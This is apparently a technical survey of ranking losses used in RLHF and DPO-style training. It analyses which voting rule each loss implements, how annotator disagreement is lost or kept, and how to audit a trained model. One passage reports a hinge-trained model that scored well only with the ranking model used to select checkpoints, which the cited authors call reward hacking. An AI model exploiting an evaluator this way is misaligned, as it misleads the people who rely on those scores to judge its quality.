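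Training on only the majority label for each pair restores pairwise majority consistency for any loss, convex or not, that never rises as the gap widens and can fall below its value at a gap of zero. If some feature weights produce the majority ranking, multiplying them all by a large enough number widens every gap and brings the total loss as close as we like to its lowest possible value. Any other ranking puts at least one majority pair in the wrong order, and the loss on that pair is at least its value at a gap of zero.

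With the hinge, a wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least δ, and the total loss reaches zero once every gap is at least δ. The theorem requires the margin δ to be positive, because at δ = 0 equal scores also have zero loss. It also assumes no penalty on the weights, since such a penalty would grow as the weights are scaled up.

The guarantee applies only if the features can express the majority ranking. Ge and colleagues show that they sometimes can't, even when they can express every individual voter's ranking. They use this to prove that, with linear scores, no rule that depends only on majority directions satisfies Pareto optimality.

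Their construction has nine responses with four features each. Eight of them have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the ninth, c*, has the value 1/5 for all four features. The score of c* is a fifth of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight responses has that largest absolute weight as its score, so c* can never come first.

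The majorities put c* ahead of every other response, but any rule must place some response d above it. For each possible d, Ge and colleagues give rankings for five voters that produce the same majorities and in which all five prefer c* to d. A rule that uses only the majorities gives the same ranking for any voters with these majorities, so it places d above c* even when all five prefer c*.

Giving the rule slightly more information fixes the problem. Ge and colleagues propose choosing the top response by Copeland score, then the second, and so on, while excluding any ranking that the features can't produce or that contradicts a unanimous preference. This method needs only the majority's preference in each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, and it involves solving on the order of m² small linear programs. However, it doesn't minimise a loss, so a developer could not apply it by changing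 a setting in a standard training program.

### One vote per pair

Xiao and colleagues apply the same lemma to datasets in which exactly one person judges each pair. The weights are again 0 or 1, so the Bradley–Terry loss satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice, but they call the result "largely incidental" because each pair gets one label to avoid the cost of hiring a second labeler.

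The theorem still holds when each pair has one vote, but the majority label is then just that voter's label. The theorem guarantees that the model reproduces the recorded labels when they form a ranking, which may differ from the population's majority ranking. In the five-voter example, suppose a randomly chosen voter judges each pair. Everyone prefers b to c, so only the other two labels can vary.

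| Labels for a and b, a and c | Ranking | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| a over b, a over c | a > b > c | 36% |
| b over a, a over c | b > a > c | 24% |
| b over a, c over a | b > c > a | 16% |
| a over b, c over a | none, the labels form a cycle | 24% |

The labels produce the majority ranking only 36% of the time, and b comes first more often than a. When the labels form a cycle, the Bradley–Terry loss ties b and c although all five voters prefer b. Xiao and colleagues also note that Pareto optimality fails with one label per pair, but their example uses a single labeler whose own preferences form a cycle. The example here shows that it can fail even when every voter is consistent. The labels are even less likely to match the majority ranking when there are more responses. With four responses, 60% support for the majority ranking on each pair, and a different person judging each pair, all six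 labels match it only about 5% of the time.

The result changes if one person judges all the responses to a prompt. The labels then form that person's ranking, so there is no cycle, and the trained scores reproduce that ranking. With the five voters, there is a 60% chance of a > b > c and a 40% chance of b > c > a. Having one person judge all the responses may be closer to practice. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of training InstructGPT, an early chat model, in which each labeler received between four and nine responses to rank, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. They argue that the labelers didn't have to give a strict ranking, so cycles remain possible.

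Other datasets collect several judgements per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) names four in which people or language-model judges often split: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. According to *RE-PO* (2025), the MultiPref training set has 227 identifiable annotators, whereas the data that paper derives from UltraFeedback has a single virtual annotator. The one-label assumption therefore fits some public datasets but not others. It is hard to check for commercial models because developers of major models almost entirely stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

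Even if every pair has only one label, shared features can pool the labels from similar prompts, as in the earlier example with 1,000 prompts. Each label's expected value is the vote share, so the Bradley–Terry loss again approaches Borda, and the hinge loss approaches the rule it produces when every vote is used.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes this pooling in reward models, which convert each response into a list of numbers called an embedding. Responses with the same embedding must have the same score, so the model can fit only the average vote share over all pairs with the same two embeddings. A finer embedding separates different responses that a coarse one treats as identical, but it can also expose cycles that no scores can fit. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the total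 error was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size.

Xiao and colleagues' explanation therefore applies only to a model that fits each label individually and so learns one person's choice on each pair. A model that generalises across prompts recovers more of the population's preferences, but it combines them as if every vote counted, which does not guarantee a majority ranking.

### What a majority label leaves out

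With majority labels, a pair with a 51% majority gets the same label as a unanimous pair, and the hinge loss can give both a score gap of δ. If δ = 1 and the model generates responses in proportion to exp(score), it produces the preferred response 73% of the time for both pairs.

Xiao and colleagues themselves regard this kind of loss as a problem. They propose that if three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a model should produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The Bradley–Terry loss on vote shares does this exactly. Copeland RLHF cannot, because it gives a three–two vote the same label as a unanimous one. A developer therefore has to choose between following every majority and matching the vote shares.

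Majority labels also magnify sampling error. If 60% of a population prefers i to j, a random sample of five people has a majority for j about 32% of the time, and a sample of 25 about 15% of the time. When the dataset keeps every vote, a mistaken three–two result for j adds only 0.2 to j's net Borda score, but as a majority label it has the same weight as a correct unanimous result.

Small panels make this worse. In one corpus that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, each item has two expert annotators, who disagree 50.1% of the time, so about half of the majority labels depend on how the developers break ties. Under different tie-breaking rules, the measured disagreement between two groups of annotators ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%.

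Discarding disagreement affects the trained model. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that standard reward models clearly favour one response even when annotators disagree. Using vote shares helps only partly. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry loss can express disagreement only by narrowing the gap between the two responses' scores, so a small gap may mean either that people are divided or that they all find the responses similar. Fang and colleagues train a model to predict a variance as well as a score, using two rough quality labels per response to fix the scale, and report better results than their baselines on all four datasets.

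Estimating which annotators are reliable also requires separate votes. *RE-PO* makes such estimates while training a language model on MultiPref. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, from 36.7% to 41.1%. The method gives less weight to a sizeable group of annotators, some of whom may hold minority views.

Majority labels suit a developer who wants every majority to count equally and has enough votes to identify each one. The raw vote counts are still worth storing, because nobody can recover them from the labels.

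## Choosing between the hinge and other loss shapes

A developer who wants majorities to decide without discarding individual votes can change the shape of the loss instead of the labels. The hinge ignores votes whose margin is met, but its loss on a contradicted vote keeps growing as the scores of the two responses move apart.

### Flat on one side or on both

The ramp loss, min(2δ, max(0, δ − gap)), is the hinge loss capped at 2δ. Like the hinge, it is flat for gaps above δ, but it is also flat for gaps below −δ. The sigmoid loss, σ(−gap/τ), has a similar shape but is smooth, and its temperature τ sets the width of the sloping part. The table gives the force of a single vote at three values of the gap, with δ = τ = 1.

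| Loss | Preferred response 3 behind | Level | Preferred response 3 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Ramp | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The five voters from the background section show what the second flat side changes. Three of them rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a. Suppose training starts from equal scores and uses plain gradient descent with δ = 1. As long as no gap exceeds the margin, the hinge and the ramp are the same function, so the scores move the same way under both. Response b leads at first. At a training time of 0.5 it is one margin above c, and the unanimous votes for b over c no longer affect the scores. Response a then catches up with b at a time of about 0.83, when both are one margin above c.

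From here the two losses differ. The 60% who prefer a to b push a up with a net force of 0.2. Under the hinge, the 40% who prefer c to a pull a down with a force of 0.4 as soon as it rises any further, so a stays level with b. Under the ramp, those voters have no effect once a is more than a margin above c, so a keeps rising until it is a margin above b, at a training time of about 4.2. The final ranking under the ramp is a > b > c.

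### Why two flat sides lead to Kemeny

Copeland and Kemeny agree on this example, so the ramp could match either rule. It computes the Kemeny rule exactly as long as scores are free, there is no penalty and every pair has equally many votes.

The proof reuses the random rounding from the hinge calculation, which moves every score to a whole multiple of δ. A gap of a margin or more stays at least that wide, so its loss does not change. A smaller gap becomes either zero or one margin, and its average loss stays the same because the ramp is a straight line in between. Some list of whole multiples of δ is therefore optimal. If that list contains ties, the tied responses can be placed a margin apart, in any order or its reverse. Each vote between tied responses has a loss of δ in the tie, 0 in one order and 2δ in the other. The average loss of the two orders therefore equals the loss of the tie,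 and at least one order is no worse than the tie. So some strict ranking is optimal, and its loss is 2δ times the number of votes it contradicts (counted in shares), which is the number Kemeny minimises.

If we add independent Gumbel noise with scale τ to each score and then rank the responses, response i ranks above j with probability σ((s(i) − s(j))/τ). The sigmoid loss is therefore the average number of disagreements over these random rankings, so it can't fall below Kemeny's minimum. For any τ, multiplying the scores of a Kemeny ranking by a large enough number brings the loss as close to that minimum as we like.

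Neither loss approaches Copeland, because contradicting a large majority still adds more loss than contradicting a small one. The difference appears when majorities form a cycle, for example when 55% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 70% prefer c to a.

| Rule or loss | Result |
|---|---|
| Copeland | three-way tie |
| Kemeny, ramp, sigmoid | b > c > a |
| Borda, Bradley–Terry | c > b > a |
| Hinge, no penalty | b and c tie, above a |

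Kemeny's rule overrides the weakest majority, the 55% for a over b, and follows the other two. Copeland's rule ignores the sizes of the majorities, so it leaves the options tied. As the previous section explained, a developer using a pairwise loss gets Copeland's rule by training on majority labels.

The second flat side makes the loss non-convex. A ramp has no slope for a vote that starts more than δ on the wrong side, so if i starts 1.5δ below j, training does not correct the pair even when everyone prefers i. SLiC-HF would have this problem with a ramp, because its scores are log-probabilities of whole texts, which can easily differ by more than its margin of 1 before training starts. The later variant of SLiC would avoid it at the start of training, because every log-ratio starts at zero, where the ramp has its full slope for every vote.

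Two-sided losses can also take a long time to depart from Borda. With the sigmoid at τ = 1, b stays ahead of a in the five-voter example until a training time of nearly 12. In the profile where 51% of people rank c first and the rest rank it last, the ramp with δ = 1 takes a training time of about 0.75 to separate the unanimous pairs, but c doesn't get a margin above b until about 56. A developer who stops early or penalises the scores heavily will therefore get something close to Borda from these losses too.

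### Soft Copeland and Soft Kemeny

An and colleagues propose two losses that level off on both sides, and name them after the rules they are meant to approximate. Soft Kemeny is the sigmoid loss above. Soft Copeland is

−tanh[β(σ(gap/τ) − ½)] + (μ/2) · gap²,

where β controls how abruptly the first term levels off. The second term, whose weight is written here as μ, keeps the gaps finite.

Their proof for Soft Kemeny shows that, as the temperature falls to zero, any limit of a sequence of minimisers has the fewest disagreements among the rankings the model can produce. This agrees with the calculation above but assumes that a minimiser exists at each temperature. With unconstrained scores and no penalty there usually isn't one, because the loss approaches Kemeny's minimum without reaching it. The theorem is more useful for models with bounded scores, where lowering the temperature brings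 the loss closer to counting disagreements.

The results for Soft Copeland are weaker. One theorem shows that, for a single pair, the best gap is finite and on the majority's side, which is also true of the hinge for any split vote with a majority. The other holds the scores fixed and shows that a smoothed tally of each response's wins minus losses approaches the exact tally. But a win in this tally means only that the model scores one response above another, so the result holds for any list of distinct scores. Neither theorem shows that minimising the loss ranks responses by their Copeland scores among the voters.

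A short calculation suggests that it does not. If h(gap) is the tanh expression, the first term averages to −(2p − 1) · h(gap) over the voters on a pair. When β is large and the gaps are wide, h is close to 1 or −1, so the term is close to twice the share of contradicted votes, minus one. Its sum over all pairs is again Kemeny's count, up to a constant. A 90% majority still has four times the influence of a 60% majority, whereas the two have equal influence under Copeland.

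A large μ moves the result towards Borda. Near zero, h is close to β · gap/(4τ), and the best score for response i among m responses is then approximately

s(i) = β · B(i)/(4τμm),

where B(i) is the net Borda score. "Soft Copeland" trained on every vote therefore ranges from Borda to Kemeny, depending on the regularisation.

An and colleagues also state that a vote pushes the gap in its favour until the gap reaches β/(4τμ). Their proof uses the first term's maximum force, but that force weakens as the gap widens. With β = τ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the stated limit is 25, but the second term already outweighs the vote at a gap of about 3.2.

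The simulations use 5, 7 and 9 alternatives, each with its own free score. Vote shares come from clear utilities, sharply separated utilities, near-ties or majority cycles. In a second experiment, each comparison comes from one of several hidden groups with different utilities. An and colleagues report that Soft Copeland usually finds the Copeland winner when the majorities are stable, and that Soft Kemeny comes closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry does. But finding the Copeland winner is weak evidence for Copeland over Kemeny, because both rules rank a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

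The Bradley–Terry loss is reported to stay far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences come from a single scale of utility, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If vote shares rise with the difference in utility, as they do in the usual models, a response with higher utility has a larger vote share against every rival and therefore a higher Borda score. With equal sampling, the Bradley–Terry loss then recovers the Kemeny ranking exactly. Sampling noise, incomplete training or an unusual way of generating the votes could explain the reported gap.

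An and colleagues limit their claims to population optima in synthetic settings, and leave sampling noise, misspecified models and large annotation projects to later work. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review by two of the same authors, still lists aggregating plural preferences among the field's open problems.

### Is the hinge "Borda-like" and Pareto optimal?

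An and colleagues label the hinge "Borda-like scoring" in a table that also marks it as satisfying Pareto optimality but not guaranteeing that a majority favourite or a Condorcet winner ranks first. The marks come from earlier papers and standard voting results. The paper has no separate proof for the hinge, and its simulations compare only Bradley–Terry and the two new losses.

Both failures occur. When 51% of people rank c first, the unpenalised hinge still puts b above c. The term "Borda-like" is accurate for a strong penalty or a short training run, where the hinge ranks exactly by Borda. Without a penalty, the term is loose at best, since the hinge ties a and b for the five voters while Borda puts b first.

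The Pareto mark needs a qualification. With free scores, equal comparisons and complete individual rankings, the hinge never reverses a unanimous preference. Suppose that a majority prefers i to j, and that i has at least as large a vote share as j against every third response. If the scores put j above i, swapping them lowers the loss on the direct comparison, because the scores now agree with the majority. The loss on comparisons with third responses can't rise, because the higher score now belongs to the response with at least as large a vote share. So scores with j above i can't be optimal. As shown earlier, a unanimous preference for i meets both conditions.

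But the hinge can tie two responses even when everyone prefers one of them, which violates Pareto optimality as defined in the table, where the unanimous favourite must rank above the other. Suppose there are nine responses and everyone ranks i directly above j. 60% of people put both above the other seven, 40% put both below, and opinion among the seven is evenly split. If i and j tie one margin above the rest, the comparisons involving either of them have a total loss of 12.2δ. Lowering j to the level of the others raises this to 12.6δ, and raising i a margin above j raises it to 14δ. The tie is the only optimum, by the balance condition.

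The theorem by Ge and colleagues shows that even the weaker guarantee fails with shared features. The table's mark is therefore correct for the hinge with free scores and a penalty strong enough to produce Borda, but not in general.

### What consistency theory rules out

Statisticians call a training loss consistent with a target if minimising the loss always minimises the target too. In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) consider a target equal to the total weight of preferences that a ranking contradicts, which here is the Kemeny count. Minimising this target is NP-hard, whereas computers can minimise most convex functions efficiently. The paper therefore concludes that no convex loss is consistent with the target unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

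That argument does not settle whether convex losses work when the best ranking is easy to find, so Duchi and colleagues consider a low-noise condition. If majorities prefer i to j and j to k, then i's lead over k must be at least as large as the other two leads combined. Majorities of 60% for a over b, 60% for b over c and 70% for a over c just meet this condition, since the leads are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Under this condition there can be no cycles, so sorting by majority gives the Kemeny ranking.

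Even in this setting, no convex loss on pairwise gaps is consistent in general. One theorem proves this for losses that weight each preference by its strength, and another for losses that use that strength to set a margin. Developers therefore can't remove the inconsistency by choosing a better convex curve or a better formula for the margin.

The 60–60–70 example shows how the hinge fails. Set δ = 1 and give a, b and c scores of 1, t and 0.

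| Comparison | Loss |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.8 + 0.2t |
| b and c | 1 − 0.2t |
| a and c | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.4 |

The total loss is the same for every t from 0 to 1, so b can tie with a, tie with c or fall anywhere between them. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would separate all three but raise the loss to 2.5. If the majority for a over b drops to 55%, the leads become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. These more than meet the condition, but the hinge now has a single optimum, in which a and b tie.

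In both cases the hinge gives responses tied scores but doesn't reverse their order. It also can't reverse them whenever the low-noise condition holds, every pair has a majority, and all pairs have the same number of votes. Under these conditions, a response that beats another also does better against every third response, so the swapping argument rules out a reversal.

The same reasoning limits what the theorems imply for Bradley–Terry. If one response beats another directly and does better against every third response, it has the higher Borda score. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore recovers the majority ranking in every such low-noise case, provided that every pair is compared equally often and the scores are unconstrained. Duchi and colleagues allow the total weight of preferences to differ from pair to pair, and an inconsistency result for Bradley–Terry requires this, whereas the hinge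 fails even when the totals are equal.

Agreement-based margins also handle the 60–60–70 example correctly. If each margin equals the lead in votes, scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give every pair its best gap. This works because the two smaller leads sum to the largest, which rarely happens in real data. The theorem on margins shows that no such formula works in every low-noise case once weights can vary.

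Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) report in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* that Calauzènes and co-authors proved in 2012 that no convex loss on a list of scores is consistent with pairwise disagreement if the model then sorts by score. Ramaswamy and Agarwal also show that any consistent convex method must learn a number of functions that grows with the square of the number of items, so one score per response is not enough.

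*Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2018) describes a method that uses least squares to learn m(m − 1)/2 quantities for m items, one for each pair, and then searches for the ranking with the least estimated disagreement. The learning step is convex, leaving the hard problem to the search. The search is manageable for the small sets of responses that developers usually compare, since four responses have 24 possible rankings and ten have about 3.6 million. But the method outputs a ranking of a given set, so a developer who needs a single reward for each response would still have to convert the ranking into scores.

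Duchi and colleagues instead combine several people's preferences before applying the loss. They prove that convex losses can then be consistent with targets such as NDCG, a measure of search quality that gives more weight to errors near the top of the list. Using majority labels is a simple form of the same idea, since it also resolves disagreement before training.

All these results assume that the model can assign any score to any item. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) studies linear models and small neural networks whose weights have a size limit. Such a model must give similar inputs similar scores, and the paper shows that a low hinge, exponential or sigmoid loss then gives no useful guarantee about ranking errors. Letting the model abstain on any pair of inputs closer together than a distance γ restores a guarantee. For a linear model with weights of size at most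 W, the excess ranking error is at most the excess hinge loss divided by the smaller of Wγ and 1, apart from terms for what the model class can't fit. With W = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is ten times the excess loss. The bound grows without limit as γ shrinks, so a low training loss is the least reliable evidence of correct order when two responses are nearly identical.

### Removing the corner

The ties come from the corner of the hinge. Uematsu and Lee work out when this matters for three items in their two-class setting of good and bad items. In voting terms, the hinge keeps all three apart only under two conditions:

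- the votes for the middle item over the worst outnumber all the votes for the worst over either of the others;
- the votes for the best item over the middle outnumber all the votes against the best.

The balance condition gives the same test for any three responses in a majority ranking. In the 60–60–70 example, the full order fails because 0.6 does not exceed 0.4 + 0.3.

Uematsu and Lee also prove that in the two-class setting, any convex, non-increasing loss keeps the strict order if it is differentiable everywhere and has a negative slope at zero. This covers the squared hinge but not the ordinary hinge. For the same reason, a loss of this kind can't tie i and j when everyone prefers i to j, provided that scores are free, comparisons count equally and individual rankings are complete. If the two were tied, they would have the same gap to every third response, and comparisons with those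 responses would push i up at least as strongly as j. Their direct comparison pushes i up and j down, so the net push can't be zero on both, as it would have to be at a minimum.

Slightly rounding the hinge's corner is therefore enough to remove exact ties, but the resulting gaps between scores may be too small to notice. Uematsu and Lee use such a hinge in one of their proofs, and its scores approach those of the ordinary hinge as the rounded part shrinks. When the gaps are that small, a little training noise could decide the order.

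Squaring the hinge changes the rule much more. If no gap exceeds the margin, the loss on a pair is δ² + gap² − 2δ(2p − 1) · gap, with the gap measured from i to j. Adding up the pairs and setting the derivative to zero gives, for scores that sum to zero,

s(i) = δ · B(i)/m.

These are exact Borda scores without any penalty. The solution holds whenever the range of net Borda scores is at most m. For the five voters, the range is 2 and m is 3, so the squared hinge puts b first, whereas the ordinary hinge ties a and b. The 51% profile, with a range of 4 and four responses, also meets this condition. A developer who squares the hinge to make optimisation smoother is often choosing Borda. Squaring also gives badly contradicted votes more influence, because their force grows with the gap, which makes the result more sensitive to labelling mistakes.

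In the two-class setting, Bradley–Terry allows every pair to have its own best gap at the same time, which neither hinge does. Uematsu and Lee show that among smooth convex losses meeting mild conditions, only a narrow family has this property, including the Bradley–Terry and exponential losses. Log-odds add up from one item to the next in this setting, so scores can match all of them.

### Using vote shares as features

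Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, keep the hinge and change what it acts on. They describe each response by its vote shares against all the responses, and train a linear support vector machine to predict which member of a pair has the majority. The score of response i is then

s(i) = Σ over k of α(k) · p(i,k),

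where the machine learns the weights α(k) and a response's share against itself counts as ½. This combines majority labels with features that preserve the size of each majority.

Equal weights reproduce Borda. Given enough data, the method recovers the majority ranking whenever some choice of weights puts every majority winner above the loser, a condition that Rajkumar and Agarwal call generalized low noise. This condition is broader than the one for Borda and Bradley–Terry fitting, which recover the ranking when equal weights already put every majority winner above the loser. Duchi and colleagues use "low noise" for a different, stricter condition on the leads.

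For the five voters, equal weights fail because b's unanimous win over c puts b above a. Weights of 1 for comparisons against a and b, and 0 for comparisons against c, give scores of 1.1 for a, 0.9 for b and 0.4 for c. These scores match the majority ranking, so the condition holds.

It also holds for the 51% profile, but barely. There, c comes first and x stays above y only if the combined weight on comparisons with b and c is more than 49 times the combined weight on comparisons with x and y. The order of b and c then depends on one-percentage-point differences in vote share, which a developer could measure reliably only with thousands of votes per pair. If the majorities form a cycle, no weights satisfy the condition.

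The method also needs votes on every response it scores, because the votes are its features, so it can't replace a reward model that has to judge new text. A developer could use it to rank the responses people have already compared, then train a reward model on that ranking.

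## Auditing a trained model for how it treats disagreement

The ranking a loss produces can be calculated if the model's scores can vary independently and training fully minimizes the loss. Large language models rarely meet either condition, so a particular model has to be tested to learn how it combines conflicting votes. Several experiments compare the hinge with other losses, but they measure the quality of the model's answers, which is weak evidence of the voting rule it follows.

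### Training experiments with the hinge loss

Zhao and colleagues presented SLiC-HF in 2023 as an alternative to RLHF that needs fewer computing resources. RLHF usually relied on the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and often kept four models in memory during training, whereas SLiC-HF needed only the model being trained. They fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters, very small by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model then compared the T5 model's summaries with human-written ones.

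| Method | Average length (words) | Win rate against human summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.6 | 45.0 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best-ranked candidates | 28.3 | 65.4 |
| SLiC-HF on human comparisons | 41.0 | 82.9 |
| SLiC-HF on candidates compared by the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2 |

Shown four summaries for each of 100 posts, human raters picked SLiC-HF's as the best 73% of the time and the human-written one 13% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also compared SLiC-HF with a PPO-trained model almost eight times as large. SLiC-HF won 66% of these comparisons when a ranking model had chosen its training pairs and 56% when a reward model had, though the second result was not statistically significant. But its summaries were longer, and the two systems did about equally well at similar lengths.

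Those results compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the hinge loss. Liu and colleagues varied only the loss, the definition of the score and the source of the training pairs. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language-model judge preferred to a reference answer. To make the "sampled pairs", the model generated responses, rejection sampling selected some of them, and a ranking model compared those.

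| Loss and score | Summaries, human pairs | Summaries, sampled pairs | Dialogue, human pairs | Dialogue, sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic on log-ratios (DPO) | 67.7 | 71.9 | 24.0 | 41.0 |
| Hinge on log-ratios | 66.6 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 38.6 |
| Hinge on log-probabilities (as in SLiC) | 60.5 | 69.3 | 15.7 | 32.6 |

With log-ratios as scores, the logistic and hinge losses differ by at most 2.4 points, while changing the training pairs moves the dialogue results by about 16 points. For models trained on sampled pairs, human ratings slightly favoured the logistic loss on summaries (4.02 against 3.97 out of 5) and the hinge loss on dialogue (3.60 against 3.37). The hinge loss on plain log-probabilities did worse with the judge, even though on summaries it got the highest win rates from the ranking model, which was also used to choose the checkpoints. Liu and colleagues call this reward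 hacking.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared six losses on summarisation, including the hinge, logistic and squared losses. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, peaking at a similar level and distance. The best coefficient β depended on the loss and the evaluation. In one experiment, most losses other than the squared ones did best at a β of about 10, which for a hinge means a margin of 0.1. In another, the best values were between 0.1 and 1, which for a hinge means a margin of 1 to 10.

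A larger comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), also found little difference. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times each with DPO and 19 variants, including a hinge version. No variant did significantly better than DPO on school mathematics problems. The test could have missed moderate effects, because one variant scored 4.1 points higher and still fell short of the significance threshold. The training pairs also came from mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the experiment provides no evidence about how a loss treats people who want different things.

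Experiments with flipped labels look more relevant to disagreement. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama models with DPO, IPO (a squared loss) and SLiC while flipping up to half of the labels. Accuracy on clean test data fell towards 50% similarly under all three losses. It held up longer when the model's internal representations clearly separated the two kinds of example.

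Randomly flipping labels is a poor way to simulate conflicting preferences. It shrinks every lead in votes by the same factor, so if each label is more likely to be kept than flipped, the Borda order and the majorities stay the same. Im and Li also tried labels drawn from a single reward scale, where Borda and Copeland agree too. A loss could pass both tests and still rank the majority's favourite second when groups of people rank the responses differently.

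### Why win rates do not reveal the voting rule

A win rate can show that a loss has damaged the model's answers or that a margin is badly tuned, but not how the model resolved disagreement, partly because the evaluation itself combines raters' votes. Zhao and colleagues gave each human evaluation task to three raters and took the majority choice, so a 2–1 vote counted as much as a 3–0 vote.

Suppose that on every prompt 60% of people prefer system A's answer and the other 40% are dissatisfied with it. A majority of three random raters then chooses A about 65% of the time. A would have the same win rate if everyone agreed on every prompt and A had the better answer on 65% of them.

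The result also depends on the model's opponent. Of the five voters in the earlier example, three rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a. Against a baseline that always answers c, a model that answers a wins 60% of votes and a model that answers b wins all of them. When the two models are compared directly, the one that answers a wins with 60%. A fixed baseline can therefore favour Borda's choice, b, while a direct comparison favours the majority's choice, a. Both SLiC-HF and Liu and colleagues' experiments used fixed reference texts.

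Automated judges hide disagreement in another way. On one dataset with several human votes per pair, *Diverging Preferences* found that a language-model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where the votes split and 73.1% of pairs where people agreed.

Different losses may also give similar results after a short training run because they apply nearly the same voting rule. Tang and colleagues show that near the starting model, smooth losses in their family act like the squared loss, which ranks by Borda when scores are free and comparisons are equal. The hinge also ranks by Borda until some gap reaches the margin.

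### How often annotators split

*Diverging Preferences* examines individual votes in MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each of about 12,000. People disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Strong preferences on both sides were rarer, at 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The original public version of HelpSteer2 excludes examples with high disagreement, so an auditor who downloads it would underestimate how often people disagree.

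Most of the disagreement reflects taste or interpretation. In a hand-labelled sample, differences in length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The paper then trained reward models on these datasets, using either all the votes or one majority label per pair. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, using all the votes reduced the model's average confidence on agreed MultiPref pairs from 79% to 67%, but did not help it tell split pairs from other pairs. The test treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement and measured how often a strongly split pair had a smaller gap than another pair, where guessing gives 50%. With majority labels, this happened 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. With all the votes, the rates were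 44% and 49%.

This result is consistent with the calculation that Bradley–Terry gaps follow vote shares. The test used unseen pairs, so the models had to predict disagreement as well as fit it. It also counted pairs that most people called a tie among the "other" pairs, and those have small gaps too. If an auditor finds similar gaps on split and agreed pairs in a hinge-trained model, that does little to show that the hinge loss is responsible, since Bradley–Terry models can show the same pattern. The auditor needs to compare the model with a second one trained on the same data from the same starting point, but with the logistic loss.

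### Running the audit

No published study appears to have run such an audit on a language model trained with a hinge loss. The procedure below follows from the calculations in the earlier sections.

The audit starts with people's votes on responses. Borda and Copeland always agree when there are only two responses, so some prompts need at least three. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only two responses per prompt, so they can support only part of the audit. Ideally, the same people compare all the responses to a prompt, so that the auditor can check whether each person's ranking is consistent.

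Confirming a narrow majority takes many votes. If 60% of the sample prefers one response, it takes about 92 votes before a 95% confidence interval excludes a tie, compared with about 12 votes for a 75% majority. To save money, an auditor can collect a few votes on many prompts, then collect a larger second batch only on the prompts where Borda and Copeland seem to disagree. The vote shares should come only from the second batch, because chance in the first batch partly determined which prompts were selected.

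Votes on the training prompts test how the loss combined the data it received. Votes on new prompts also test how well the model generalises, so a developer should use both if possible. A developer who has the resources for a small training run can also train a hinge model and a logistic model on the collected votes, and will then know exactly what the training data contained.

The auditor then reads the score that the loss acted on, which is a reward, a log-ratio or a log-probability depending on the method. These scores rank only the responses in the audit. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* that the gap between two responses' scores can widen while both responses become less likely. The model may then mostly write something that nobody compared, so sampling its answers is also worthwhile.

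Next, the auditor plots the gap against the vote share, using only prompts with two responses so that no third response affects the gap. The auditor then divides the typical gap at a 95% vote share by the typical gap at 60%, which gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the units of the score. This ratio should be 1 for an unpenalised hinge, 4.5 if the gap is proportional to the lead in votes, and about 7.3 for unpenalised Bradley–Terry.

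The share of votes whose margin δ is met shows how far training has progressed. Two people who disagree about a pair can't both have their margin met, so the ceiling for each pair is the majority's share of its votes. If half the pairs are unanimous and half split 60–40, the ceiling is 80% of all votes. A hinge-trained model near the ceiling scores most majority-preferred responses at least δ above the alternative. If no gap between scores within a prompt exceeds δ, the hinge loss is still linear, which suggests the model ranks responses by Borda count. On data with one vote per pair, the ceiling is 100%, even if people outside the dataset would disagree with those votes.

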